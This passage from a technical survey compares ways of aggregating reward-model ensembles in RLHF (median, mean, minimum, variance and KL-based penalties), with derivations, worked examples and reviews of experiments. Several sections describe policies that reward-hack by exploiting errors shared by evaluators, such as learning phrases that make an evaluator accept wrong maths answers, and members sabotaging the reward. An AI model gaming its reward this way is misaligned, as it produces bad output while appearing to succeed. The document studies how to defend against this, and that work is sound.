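A more sophisticated statistic would not solve the problem. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can recover the shared error from the members' scores without further assumptions or outside evidence. The proof is a substitution. Start with any true qualities and errors that would produce the observed scores. Choose any function h that assigns a number to each response and averages to zero over the responses to a prompt. Then add h to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error:

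rᵢ = (q + h) + (eᵢ − h).

The scores are unchanged, and so is everything computed from them, including the median and the disagreement. But the shared error has changed by −h, and h could have been almost anything.

Response D's scores average 2.0. They could come from a quality of 2 with no shared error, or from a quality of −1 with a shared error of 3.

One way around the limit is to assume a structure for the errors, and the other is to use an external check. Afrin and Shihab cite CARE, a method that takes the first approach. It models the scores as the result of a hidden quality and hidden confounding factors, and can separate the two if that model is right.

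*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* shows that such a check can be sparse. In an extended run on grade-school mathematics, the policy learned phrases and repetitions that made the evaluator accept wrong answers. When the evaluator was given the correct answer for 10% of the training prompts, accuracy remained stable. With 1%, it declined only slightly. However, correct answers to such problems are easy to obtain and unambiguous, which is rarely true of the tasks that need a learned reward model.

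### How far search can inflate the score

Variance describes a typical response, but best-of-n selects an extreme one. Afrin and Shihab derive their limit on the resulting overstatement, mentioned earlier, from the assumption that the mean's error has light tails. Let z₁ to z_K be the mean errors of K candidate responses, and suppose that E[exp(λzₖ)] ≤ exp(λ²v/2) for every λ. For normal errors centred on zero, v is simply the variance of the mean error. Then, for any positive λ,

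E[max zₖ] ≤ (1/λ) · log Σ E[exp(λzₖ)] ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 log K / v), where it equals √(2v·log K). The selected response's error can't exceed the largest error among the candidates, so its expected overstatement has the same bound, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. The candidates need not be independent. By a similar argument, the expected quality lost by missing the best candidate is at most twice this bound.

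Searching a million candidates instead of a thousand multiplies the limit by only 1.4. Adding members lowers it slowly when their errors correlate. At ρ = 0.5 and K = 1,000, the limit is 2.9 with five members and would still be 2.6 with infinitely many.

The proof covers the mean and any other fixed set of weights, but not the median. It assumes a bound on the error along each fixed direction, and the median has no fixed direction because a different member can supply it for each response. A cruder argument bounds the median's overstatement at the same order, √(log K). The median's error exceeds t only if at least three of the five members' errors do, which has probability at most 5/3 times that of a single member's error exceeding t. However, this bound uses a single model's variance in place of v, so it does not prove that the median improves on one reward model.

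Afrin and Shihab also derive a bound for any rule fixed in advance, including the median, when the scores lie in a known range. In all 855 cases they computed, the bound was too loose to be useful.

The effect of shared errors is clearer for rare faults than for variances. In the earlier calculation, a fault that all five members shared on one response in 1,000 raised the expected number of exploits among 1,000 samples to about 1, roughly 100 times the number expected if errors were independent. The chance of sampling at least one exploit was 63%.

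The same fault would distort the median just as much if only three of the five members had it. Taking the mean or minimum might still rule out the response in that case, because the other two members would give it low scores.

### When the dissenting members are right

Response C is such a case. Members 1 to 3 score this bad answer at 1.8, 1.7 and 1.9, while members 4 and 5 score it at −1.5 and −1.6. The Huber calculation starts from the median of 1.7. The five distances from it are 0.1, 0, 0.2, 3.2 and 3.3, and their median is 0.2, which gives a scale of s = 0.297 and a threshold of k·s = 0.40. The three high scores keep full weight, while the two correct scores get weights of 0.40/3.2 and 0.40/3.3, or about 0.12 each. The estimate is 1.55, so C beats the good answer A, which scores 1.00. The bisquare estimator gives the two correct scores no weight at all.

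On response B, the same calculation correctly gave a low weight to the one member that scored a bad answer at 8.0. The rule cannot distinguish the two cases because it uses only the scores, and in both cases most scores lie close together and the others lie far away.

A policy that optimises the median therefore needs erroneously high scores from only a majority of members, because the reward doesn't fall if the other members' scores drop further. Under the mean, each further one-point drop in one member's score reduces the reward by 0.2. Unlike the argument about fully shared errors, this second argument counts against robust rules in particular, since the plain mean ranks C well below A.

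The experiment with four evaluators in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* suggests that training can exploit errors shared by most of an ensemble. The policy found reasoning templates that most of the evaluators scored highly, even though the reward was an average of log-probabilities, which one low rating pulls down more than it would a median. Suppose three evaluators give a wrong solution a 95% probability of being correct, and the fourth gives it 1%. The average log-probability is −1.19, far below the −0.22 of a correct solution that all four rate at 80%. The median is −0.05, which would rank the wrong solution above the correct one. Replacing the average with a median would therefore probably not have prevented the reward hacking in that run.

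Eisenstein and colleagues saw a pattern that also fits a partly shared error. In their helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After training, about 50% of responses did, both for the policy trained with the ensemble and for policies trained with three of its five members. The other two members may have scored lists lower. If so, taking the median of the five scores would have discarded their lower scores.

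### Can an average correlation reveal the problem?

The effective number of members can fail to reflect an error that a subgroup shares. Suppose members 1 to 3 always err together, on 1% of responses, while members 4 and 5 each err independently on 1%. Three of the ten pairs then have a correlation of 1 and the rest 0, so the average correlation is 0.3 and the effective number of members is 2.3. But the median fails whenever the group of three fails, which is on 1% of responses, as often as a single reward model.

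*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) draws this distinction for panels of language-model judges that vote on pairs of responses. In some of its experiments, most judges made the same mistakes, and the measured correlation rose. In others, the mistakes were concentrated in a vulnerable subgroup, and the correlation could fall even as the majority's decisions got worse.

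They tested a different remedy for each pattern. Both remedies keep the majority's decision and rank decisions by how well the votes support them, so a developer can train on the best-supported ones. The first remedy discounts votes from judges whose errors correlate. Three independent supporters count as √3, or 1.73, but three with pairwise correlations of 0.5 count as only 1.22. The second remedy counts only supporters outside the vulnerable group. If an engineer knew that members 1 to 3 formed such a group, response C would have no support left.

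No fixed rule they tested was best for both patterns, so they used a small set of trusted labels to choose among the rules. On eight outside datasets about factual accuracy, this procedure led them to a plain majority vote every time. Subgroup errors can make a majority vote wrong, but the results on these datasets give no reason to expect that this usually happens.

### How often a minority is right

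A majority vote sometimes rejects a correct answer that a minority of the panel gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% the vote missed a correct answer that some model had given. The 14% overstates how much knowledge the vote discarded, because a model that guesses among listed options is sometimes right by luck.

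Dissent deserves more weight if judges are more likely to accept bad work than to reject good work. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found a strong tendency of this kind in 14 language models that judged feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The verdicts were compared with human labels for feedback written by six models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid items. Rejecting any item with at least four negative votes caught 30.9% of them and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. *SLMJury* (2026) found a milder imbalance among smaller models. In about 60% to 65% of their errors, its three best judges accepted a wrong answer.

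A negative vote still doesn't prove a fault. About 7.5% of the feedback that Jain and colleagues studied was invalid. At that rate, the four-vote rule would reject about 23 invalid items and 42 valid ones in every 1,000, so most of its rejections would be mistaken. Choosing the threshold of four also required human labels.

*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) tested panels that judged whether computer code was correct. When the vote was close, the share of correct code they rejected rose from 7.5% to 33.7%, while the share of incorrect code they accepted rose less, from 39.1% to 53.6%. A close vote is a sign that the code is hard to judge, and the members who find fault with it are often wrong.

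The best argument for trusting the majority is that, when members err independently, three are more likely to be right than two. Suppose half of the responses are good, and each of five members misjudges good and bad responses alike 10% of the time. A good response then gets three high scores and two low ones 7.3% of the time, and a bad response does 0.8% of the time. A response with that split is therefore good about 90% of the time, so it is sensible to overrule the dissenters.

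Optimisation can reverse these odds. If the policy learns a fault that misleads members 1 to 3, and this fault appears in a fifth of its bad responses, the split occurs for about 17% of bad responses. A response with the same split is now good only about 30% of the time, so a rule that overrules the dissenters is wrong at this stage, although it was right at the start of training.

When best-of-n has hundreds of good candidates, wrongly rejecting 5% of them does little harm, but wrongly accepting a single bad one can ruin the result, because the search returns whichever response scores highest. Static panels count every mistake equally, so evidence from them understates the value of correct dissent under optimisation.

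### A different majority for each response

The formal definitions in classical robust statistics allow for contamination chosen with knowledge of the estimator, so a policy that searches for whatever the estimator overrates does not, for that reason alone, violate the theory's assumptions. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) sets out several models of contamination. In Huber's, the adversary may know the estimator and the distribution of the honest data, and choose the distribution of the bad values accordingly, but it does not see the particular honest values in the sample. In the strong contamination model, the adversary sees those values first and then decides which to replace, and with what. Huber's adversary also cannot remove good values, only add bad ones (*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, 2019).

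Seeing the sample gives the adversary little extra power over an estimate of the mean. Canonne and colleagues note that estimating the mean of normal data in d dimensions to accuracy α takes on the order of d/α² samples, whether or not the adversary has seen the honest values. Their main result is that seeing the values does matter for a different task, testing whether the mean is zero. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves that Huber's model is equivalent to a version in which the adversary adapts to the data. These results concern large samples. In an ensemble of five, the range guarantee already allows for an attacker who sees the honest scores.

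All these models assume a fixed limit on the share of bad data, and this is the assumption that fails. When members are over-optimised, that share varies from response to response and can exceed the limit. Best-of-n returns the response with the highest median score, so it favours exactly the bad responses for which the limit is exceeded.

An invented worst case shows that the median score of an ensemble can be wrong more often than any of its members. Five members can form ten different groups of three. Suppose there are ten separate faults, each of which makes a different group overrate a response, and each fault occurs in one response in 10,000. Every member belongs to six of the groups, so it is wrong on 6 responses in 10,000. The median is wrong whenever any of the ten faults occurs, which is on 10 responses in 10,000. Weighting the members by past accuracy would change nothing, because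 all five have the same record. Retraining one group to remove its fault would leave nine other faults for the policy to find.

The argument works against any scheme that chooses in advance which members to trust, but it does not overturn the range guarantee. If the corrupted members are a fixed minority, that guarantee holds however long the policy searches. The worst case also depends on members failing in groups of three, which is rare when their errors are independent.

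Reward models may share errors at a different rate on the responses that a search finds than on ordinary text. Eisenstein and colleagues measured how well their reward models agreed in ranking a policy's outputs during reinforcement learning, and found that agreement fell as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak. This suggests that many of the errors were specific to the model that supplied the reward, which is encouraging for ensembles. But that policy only had to exploit the errors of one model. A policy trained against a median gains nothing from an error in a single member, so optimisation would favour errors that three members share.

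## The case for penalising disagreement instead of discarding it

When three of five members overrate a response, a pessimistic rule lets the other two lower its reward. A low score can be mistaken too, but supporters of pessimistic rules argue that this usually does little harm, because a search for high scores favours overrated responses and usually passes over underrated ones.

### The optimizer's curse

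Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, proved that choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. Let s be the response with the highest score and b the one that is truly best. Then s scores at least as high as b, and its quality is no higher than b's, so

r_s − q_s ≥ r_b − q_b.

The errors don't affect which response is truly best, so the right-hand side averages zero. The average error in the winning score is therefore at least zero.

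In the paper's simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, all the options are equally good and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates is too high by 0.85 on average, and the highest of ten by 1.54. This bias is smaller when the options differ in quality, but it shrinks slowly as the differences grow. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction raised the published figure for expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54, even though the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time.

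*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies systems that repeatedly select the best-measured change to themselves, gives a formula that also covers options of varying quality. Suppose the scores have standard deviation s and true quality accounts for a share h² of their variance. With normal distributions, the best of K scores then exceeds the quality behind it by

(1 − h²) · s · κ_K

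on average, where κ_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal values. If quality and error both have a variance of 1, the best of 1,000 responses scores about 4.6 points above the average, and half of that lead is error. A response that scores 3 points above the average in this setting is overrated with a probability of 98%.

### Why the correction should depend on the response

The curse alone doesn't justify penalising disagreement. If every score has the same error variance, the expected overstatement is a fixed fraction of the score's lead over the average, and removing it leaves the ranking unchanged. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which mixes each estimate with a prior expectation. If quality has mean 0 and variance 1, and a response's score r has error variance v, the corrected value is

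E[q | r] = r / (1 + v).

This changes the choice only when v differs between responses. A response with a score of 3 and v = 2 has an expected quality of 1.0, while a response with a score of 2 and v = 0.25 has an expected quality of 1.6. Disagreement gives a rough estimate of v for each response, but the estimate leaves out the part of the error that all members share.

A penalty on disagreement differs from the Bayesian correction, which also raises below-average scores. The difference hardly matters in best-of-n, because low-scoring responses aren't selected anyway. As Ben-Haim points out, the Bayesian correction also requires someone to supply probability distributions.

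Neither approach removes errors that come from a badly chosen model rather than from noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that fits randomly collected historical data as closely as one likes, yet recommends a treatment whose true outcome is zero. The model fits badly at the treatment it recommends, and splitting the data between two models of the same form does not help. Two such models would agree with each other, so checking for disagreement would not reveal the error.

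### What the minimum and the variance penalty promise

Coste and colleagues justify using the minimum score on the grounds that it won't overrate a response as long as at least one member doesn't, whereas the median of five needs three such members. The minimum also has no settings to tune. They acknowledge that it can be too conservative and reduce performance somewhat.

They conclude that optimising the minimum can't lead to overoptimisation as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate the true reward. This is slightly too strong. The minimum is then a lower limit on quality, but the limit can rise while quality falls. Suppose a policy moves from responses with a quality of 5 and a minimum score of 1 to responses with a quality and minimum score of 3. The reward rises by two points while quality falls by two, because the policy has given up good responses that one member underrated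 for worse ones that all members rated accurately.

The variance penalty is meant to be less severe, since it uses all the scores. Its factor λ sets how much disagreement lowers the reward, so a policy gains less by exploiting one member whose score is wrongly high.

In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether scores that are too high do more harm than scores that are too low. They trained one policy on the minimum of five scores and another on the maximum, and the minimum gave better results on 12 of 16 benchmarks. They suggest that a prompt usually has many good answers, so a policy that misses one because its score was too low can find another, while a policy rewarded for a bad answer keeps moving towards it. The comparison supports lowering the reward when scores disagree over raising it, but it doesn't test the median, which does neither.

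### One formula for three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single formula. They imagine an adversary who decides how much weight each member gets. The weights start out equal, as a distribution p that gives each of K members 1/K. The adversary may shift them to another distribution Q to lower the average score, but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

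r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

To find it, let Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and define weights Q*ᵢ = pᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/β) / Z. Solving this definition for rᵢ and substituting gives

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log Z.

A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the adversary does best by choosing Q*. The effective reward is therefore

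r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

The weights Q* are larger for members that give lower scores. Three members overrate response C, a bad answer, but at β = 1 the two that score it lower get 95% of the weight.

When β is very large, shifting the weights costs too much and r̃ becomes the mean. When β is close to zero, the adversary can put nearly all the weight on the lowest score. For any β,

min rᵢ ≤ r̃ ≤ min rᵢ + β log K,

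so r̃ approaches the minimum as β shrinks. The variance penalty comes from expanding the logarithm in powers of 1/β:

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …,

where μ is the mean of the scores, σ² their variance and κ₃ their third central moment, which measures skew. For normally distributed scores every term after the variance is zero. For other distributions, stopping there is an approximation. The variance penalty with λ = 0.5 is the case β = 1.

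At β = 1, the full formula and the variance penalty almost agree on most of the invented responses. Both give A, the good answer, a score of 0.99, and they give C −0.69 and −0.89 respectively. They differ widely on B, which four members score near −0.5 and the fifth scores at 8.0. The full formula gives B −0.28, while the variance penalty gives it −4.58, four points below the lowest member's score.

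Hahami and colleagues warn about this. The penalty can push the reward below every member's score, which no weighting of the members could do, so it is more pessimistic than any adversary in their derivation. The approximation penalises B for the 8.0, even though that is a high score. In the full formula, that score contributes only exp(−8), which is close to zero, and raising it further could never lift the reward by more than about 0.0001.

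### Estimating disagreement from five scores

Despite this flaw, Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles. With normally distributed scores, the sample variance of K members has a relative error of √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five members. Estimates of the later terms are even less accurate, and the full formula is very sensitive to a single low score when β is small.

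An error of 71% is large enough to create an optimizer's curse in the penalty. In about 1.8% of samples of five normal values, the sample variance is less than a tenth of the true variance. If the members' errors had the same true variance on each of 1,000 responses, the members would therefore appear to agree closely on about 18 of them by chance. These responses would receive only a small penalty, so best-of-n would tend to select from among them.

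Choosing β is a separate difficulty. Hahami and colleagues set it equal to the weight of the policy's own KL penalty, which removes a setting to tune, but they note that the two need not be equal. Coste and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.01 with their pessimistic rules in reinforcement learning. With β that small, the variance penalty would be extreme, with a factor of 50. The full formula would never exceed the minimum by more than 0.016 points, so the choice between them would hardly matter.

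### What one faulty member can do

The minimum protects well against a member that scores everything too high. Such a member only loses its own veto, and the minimum can't rise without limit unless all five members' scores do. But a single member can lower the minimum by any amount, as the sabotaged member did by scoring response A2 at −6.0. The full formula gives A2 −4.39 at β = 1, so it has the same weakness.

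The variance penalty can fail in both directions. Suppose the other K − 1 members have mean m and variance v, and the remaining member scores the response at m + d. The reward is then

R(d) = m + d/K − λ · [ (K − 1)/K · v + (K − 1)/K² · d² ].

The d² term eventually outweighs d/K, so R falls without limit as d grows in either direction. A malicious member can therefore lower a good response's reward by scoring it very high. For example, if the fifth member scores A at 8.0 instead of 0.8, the reward with λ = 0.5 falls from 0.99 to −1.43.

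R is highest at d = K / (2λ(K − 1)), which is 1.25 for five members and λ = 0.5. Above that point, each increase in the member's score lowers the reward. Differentiating the rule with respect to one member's score gives the general condition:

∂R/∂rᵢ = (1/K) · [1 − 2λ(rᵢ − r̄)].

With λ = 0.5, raising a member's score lowers the reward if that score is already more than one point above the ensemble's mean. This can hurt even when nobody has tampered with the ensemble, because the reward may fall when a policy finds a real improvement that only one member recognises.

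Penalising disagreement limits how much any single member can raise the reward. With five members and λ = 0.5, one member can raise it at most 0.125 above what it would be if that member matched the average of the others. Someone who mainly fears exploits that raise the reward may accept the other risks.

Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean, as Eisenstein and colleagues do, avoids the reversal if the multiplier is small enough. No member of a five-member ensemble can score more than two population standard deviations above the mean, so with a multiplier of at most 0.5, raising a score never lowers the reward. The reward also never falls below the lowest score. A very low score can still lower the reward without limit, up to twice as fast as it would lower the plain mean.

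Yan and colleagues soften the minimum by mixing it with a "nominal" reward. Their reward model has five heads that each output a mean and a standard deviation, and the nominal reward is the mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation. With a weight of 0.6 on a nominal reward of 1.0, A2 would get 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × (−6.0) = −1.8. The loss is smaller, but the saboteur still controls it. A corrupted head that also output a very small standard deviation would supply both the nominal reward and the minimum.

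### Ignoring a limited number of low scores

If an engineer can put an upper limit m on the number of corrupted members, one compromise is to drop the m lowest scores and take the minimum of the rest. This rule drops only low scores because the minimum already ignores high outliers.

If at most m of n members are corrupted and n is at least 2m + 1, this score has a guarantee in both directions. Let h₁ ≤ h₂ ≤ … be the scores of the uncorrupted members.

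The reward is never below h₁. At most m members are corrupted, so at least one of the m + 1 lowest scores comes from an honest member. That honest score is at least h₁, and the (m + 1)-th lowest score is at least as high.

The reward also never exceeds the (m + 1)-th lowest honest score. At least m + 1 honest members score the response at or below that value, so the (m + 1)-th lowest score overall can't be above it.

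With five members and m = 1, the reward is the second-lowest score and always lies between h₁ and h₂. This rule scores A at 0.9, B at −0.5, C at −1.5, D at 1.9 and A2 at 0.9, so the good answer beats B and C by a wide margin with or without the sabotage. D, which every member overrates, still ranks first. The median of five is the same rule with m = 2.

The table compares the three settings, assuming for simplicity that each member independently overrates a bad response 10% of the time and underrates a good one 10% of the time.

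| Rule | Low scores needed to lower the reward | Bad responses that get a high reward | Good responses that get a low reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (m = 0) | 1 | 0.001% | 41% |
| Second-lowest (m = 1) | 2 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| Median (m = 2) | 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% |

The first column gives both the number of members needed to veto a good response and the number of correct dissenters needed to stop a bad one, so changing m changes both. The second-lowest score rejects C only because two members detected the fault. If one of those two were the corrupted member and scored C at 8.0, the second-lowest score would be 1.7 and C would win. The rule withstands either one corrupted member or an error shared by three honest members, but not always both at once.

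The 41% figure overstates the harm from taking the minimum in best-of-n, where plenty of other good candidates remain. In reinforcement learning, the same errors could steer a policy away from good answers that one member consistently scores too low. Using the second-lowest score, like using the minimum, requires the members' scores to be on a common scale.

### Quantiles, saturating scores and penalties without an ensemble

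A low quantile of several scores is close to the rule just described. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, gets quantiles from one network that predicts a distribution of rewards for each response, instead of from several ensemble members. The policy's reward is the average of −exp(−λr) over all the quantiles r, rather than a single low quantile. A very high r contributes almost zero to this average, while a low r contributes a large negative number. If λ = 1/β, the average ranks responses exactly as Hahami and colleagues' full formula does, because one is an increasing function of the other. It is therefore equally vulnerable to a single very low value, a weakness that the sigmoid transform discussed earlier avoids.

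The spread in Dorka's model, unlike disagreement in an ensemble, is meant to reflect differences between people, such as when some users find a response excellent and others find it poor. Penalising it produces less divisive responses, which may be worth having, but the reward model hasn't necessarily scored a divisive response wrongly.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the reward alone and make it more expensive for the policy to move towards uncertain responses. They weight the KL penalty by the variance σ² of each response's score, so the optimal policy is proportional to

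π₀(y | x) · exp( r / (β·σ²) ).

In a toy problem with three options, the chance of doing worse than the starting policy fell from 39% to well under 1%. A saboteur's power is limited here because, as one member's score becomes more extreme, the variance grows faster than the mean and the exponent approaches zero. The response then returns to roughly its original probability instead of being vetoed. However, the exponent becomes very large when members nearly agree. It would be 50/β for A and 100/β for D, the shared error, so an engineer would need to set a minimum variance.

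The pessimistic median in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is pessimistic only about statistical uncertainty, so it does not penalise differences between labellers. Pessimism alone is not enough. A proof about an existing pessimistic method without a median shows that, in the worst case, a single strategic labeller can make its policy almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. The pessimistic median's performance guarantee includes a term that grows as √(d/k), where d is the number of reward features and k the number of labellers, so the guarantee offers little assurance for an ensemble of five.

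Pessimism can also work without measuring disagreement. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) use one reward model and train a second network to predict that model's internal features on typical responses. When selecting a response, they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from its score, assuming that unusual responses have features that are hard to predict. On grade-school mathematics with 512 samples per problem, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%.

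The prediction error could in principle expose a response like D, which all members agree on, if D is unlike the responses that the second network was trained on. This doesn't contradict the proof that scores alone can't reveal a shared error, because the features contain information that the scores leave out. But an unusual response may also be very good, and the penalty would still lower its reward.

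## Do robust rules beat the plain mean in experiments?

Robust rules mostly do not beat the plain mean, at least when nobody has tampered with a member of the ensemble. In the main experiment comparing the median with the mean under optimisation, the median improved on a single reward model but usually scored a little below the mean. Pessimistic rules beat the mean in some settings, mainly those with noisy training labels. The differences between members mattered more than the choice of rule.

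The two largest comparisons date from 2023 and used reward models of at most 3 billion parameters, whereas by 2025 researchers were attacking reward models of 27 to 340 billion parameters.

### Pessimistic rules under noisy labels

Coste and colleagues compared the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty, but not the median. Their ensembles had five members that differed only in their random seeds, each with 44 million parameters in the main runs. They trained the members both with clean labels and with a quarter of the labels wrong, roughly the rate at which human annotators disagree.

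With clean labels, the choice of rule made little difference to best-of-n sampling. The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all raised the reference score by up to about 30% over the average single model, and none of them overoptimised. With noisy labels, the gain rose to about 75%, but the reference score eventually fell under the mean as n grew towards 12,500. It did not fall under the minimum or the variance penalty.

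The fall was modest. At n = 12,500 with noisy labels, the mean's choices beat those of single reward models on 57.8% of prompts, compared with 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty. These figures vary by about one point depending on which single model is the opponent, so the three rules are practically tied. A win rate measures how often a response is better, not by how much, so a few very bad choices could lower the average score while barely changing the win rate.

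The differences between the rules were clearer under reinforcement learning. With noisy labels and the smallest members (7 million parameters), the policy trained on the mean won 50.8% of comparisons with policies trained on a single reward model, compared with 57.9% for the minimum and 59.0% for the variance penalty. With members of 1.3 billion parameters, the mean won 56.2% and the variance penalty 63.1%. The standard deviations are 3 to 4 points, so these gaps are only suggestive.

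Without a KL penalty, both pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation in reinforcement learning but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing quality. The mean performed best under noise with a weight of 0.1, and a single model needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation. Coste and colleagues also extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps and raised the share of wrong labels to 35%, and the ensembles' advantage held in both cases.

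They also measured how much the members disagreed during training, which helps to explain the result. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised the mean, but only by about 20% when it optimised the mean with a variance penalty of 0.1. The policy trained on the mean was therefore moving towards responses that some members scored much higher than others. A median might have prevented some of this, since it ignores one or two extreme scores, but the experiment can't show whether it would have.

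### The median against the mean in best-of-n

Eisenstein and colleagues did test the median. Their ensemble members were T5 language models with 220 million, 770 million or 3 billion parameters, trained on human preferences instead of synthetic labels. For each task and size, they grouped 25 reward models into two kinds of five-member ensemble, one whose members came from different pretraining runs and one whose members shared a pretraining run and differed only in their fine-tuning seed.

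The table gives results for the largest members on two tasks: summarising Reddit posts, with the best of 64 samples, and continuing a dialogue helpfully, with the best of 32. Each figure is the share of prompts on which the selected response beat one from the starting policy, according to a larger reward model.

| Rule | Summaries, different pretraining | Summaries, shared pretraining | Dialogue, different pretraining | Dialogue, shared pretraining |
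|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0% | 87.3% | 81.6% | 80.5% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 87.2% | 79.7% | 78.8% |
| Median | 88.9% | 86.7% | 79.8% | 79.0% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 86.8% | 79.2% | 78.8% |
| Single model (average) | 85.3% | 85.3% | 77.9% | 77.9% |

The mean leads in every column, though never by more than 2.4 points. The pattern extends to the smaller members. Across three member sizes, two tasks and two kinds of ensemble, the mean beat the median in all 12 comparisons of the evaluator's average score, by 0.007 to 0.074 points. By the same measure, the median beat the average single model in all 12. The comparisons share prompts and data, so they are not 12 independent trials.

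Robust statistics predicts a gap in this direction when no member is badly wrong, because the median is then less precise than the mean. If single scores as extreme as the 8.0 for the invented response B had often decided the outcome of the search, the median should have beaten the mean, so such scores were apparently uncommon on these tasks.

The search was also fairly small. Best-of-64 sampling corresponds to a KL divergence of at most 3.2, compared with about 8.4 in Coste and colleagues' runs, so the candidates were less likely to include a rare but very large error.

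Pessimistic rules did best in one part of the data, the summaries scored by the smallest members. There the minimum and the standard-deviation penalty both beat the mean with either kind of ensemble. When the members had different pretraining, the evaluator's average was −0.086 for each of these two rules and −0.130 for the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance among the members was a bigger problem there, which fits the results with noisy labels. But pessimism doesn't always help when reward models are weak. The smallest members were about equally accurate on the dialogue data (66.7%, against 65.8% for summaries), and there the minimum came last among the four rules.

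Results from a second evaluator provide some support for ensembles in general but little evidence about which aggregation rule is best. In best-of-n, PaLM-2-Large, which had not seen the preference data, also preferred responses chosen by the largest ensembles to those chosen by single models. On dialogue, its judgments showed no significant difference between the ensembling techniques.

### The median against the mean in reinforcement learning

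Reinforcement learning moves a policy much further than best-of-64 does, so it is a harder test of the rules. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly to convergence with several KL penalty weights. The next table shows the average score the evaluator gave summaries at the weakest penalty, 0.01, where the pressure on the reward was greatest.

| Rule | Largest members, different pretraining | Largest members, shared pretraining | Smallest members, different pretraining | Smallest members, shared pretraining |
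|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.37 | 2.36 | −0.82 | −1.31 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 2.40 | 2.17 | −0.96 | −1.19 |
| Median | 2.43 | 2.21 | −0.87 | −1.94 |
| Single model (average) | 1.73 | 1.73 | −1.78 | −1.78 |

The median does best when the ensemble members are largest and have different pretraining. It then gains 0.70 points over a single model and slightly beats the mean. When the members are smallest and share pretraining, the median does worse than a single model. The same ensemble scored −0.96 at a penalty weight of 0.5, which keeps the policy near its starting point, so the extra optimisation under a weaker penalty made the summaries considerably worse.

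The last column seems to show the failure that critics of the median expect, since members with a common origin are more likely to overrate the same response. The standard-deviation penalty, which gives dissenting scores the most weight, performs best, followed by the mean and then the median.

The rules rank differently on the dialogue task, so one striking column of results is weak evidence about any rule. At a penalty weight of 0.025, the weakest that Eisenstein and colleagues reported for the smallest members on this task, the ensemble with shared pretraining scored 0.15 with the median and 0.04 with the mean. With different pretraining, the standard-deviation penalty scored 0.64, much worse than the median at 1.17 or the mean at 1.22.

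Across all penalty weights, sizes and tasks, there are 34 comparisons of the mean and the median for each kind of ensemble. With shared pretraining, the mean scored higher in 24 and the median in 10. With different pretraining, the mean scored higher in 19 and the median in 14, with one tie. Many of these differences are tiny, particularly under strong penalties, where the policy has barely moved. The counts are consistent with the idea that the median does relatively better when members' mistakes are less alike, but they are far from proving it.

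These comparisons have three limitations. The tables give no error bars, so a gap such as the one between −1.94 and −1.78 could be noise. They also compare rules at the same penalty weight, not at the same distance from the starting policy. A rule that produces smaller gains in reward will therefore move the policy less, and may look safer only because the policy has been optimised less. Finally, the evaluator used for both tables is the one trained on the members' own preference data, so it may overrate the same responses that the median overrates.

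### Six rules on grade-school mathematics

Checking solutions against known answers avoids the problem of a related evaluator. Afrin and Shihab did this with 320 grade-school mathematics problems in a study published in August 2026. A small language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 candidate solutions to each problem, and five reward models from three model families scored them. Each aggregation rule then chose one candidate, which counted as correct if its answer exactly matched the known one. The researchers used 200 problems to fit and calibrate the rules and the other 120 for the final comparison.

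They compared six rules, none of them a median, a trimmed mean or a Huber estimate:

- the best single reward model, chosen on the earlier problems;
- the plain mean;
- the minimum;
- a penalty on disagreement;
- a weighted mean whose weights depend on how the members' errors vary together;
- CARE, the method that models hidden confounding factors.

The mean selected a correct solution on 12 of the 120 test problems (10.0%). The minimum, the disagreement penalty and the weighted mean each did so on 13 (10.8%), CARE on 11 (9.2%) and the best single model on 9 (7.5%). No rule differed from the mean by a statistically clear margin.

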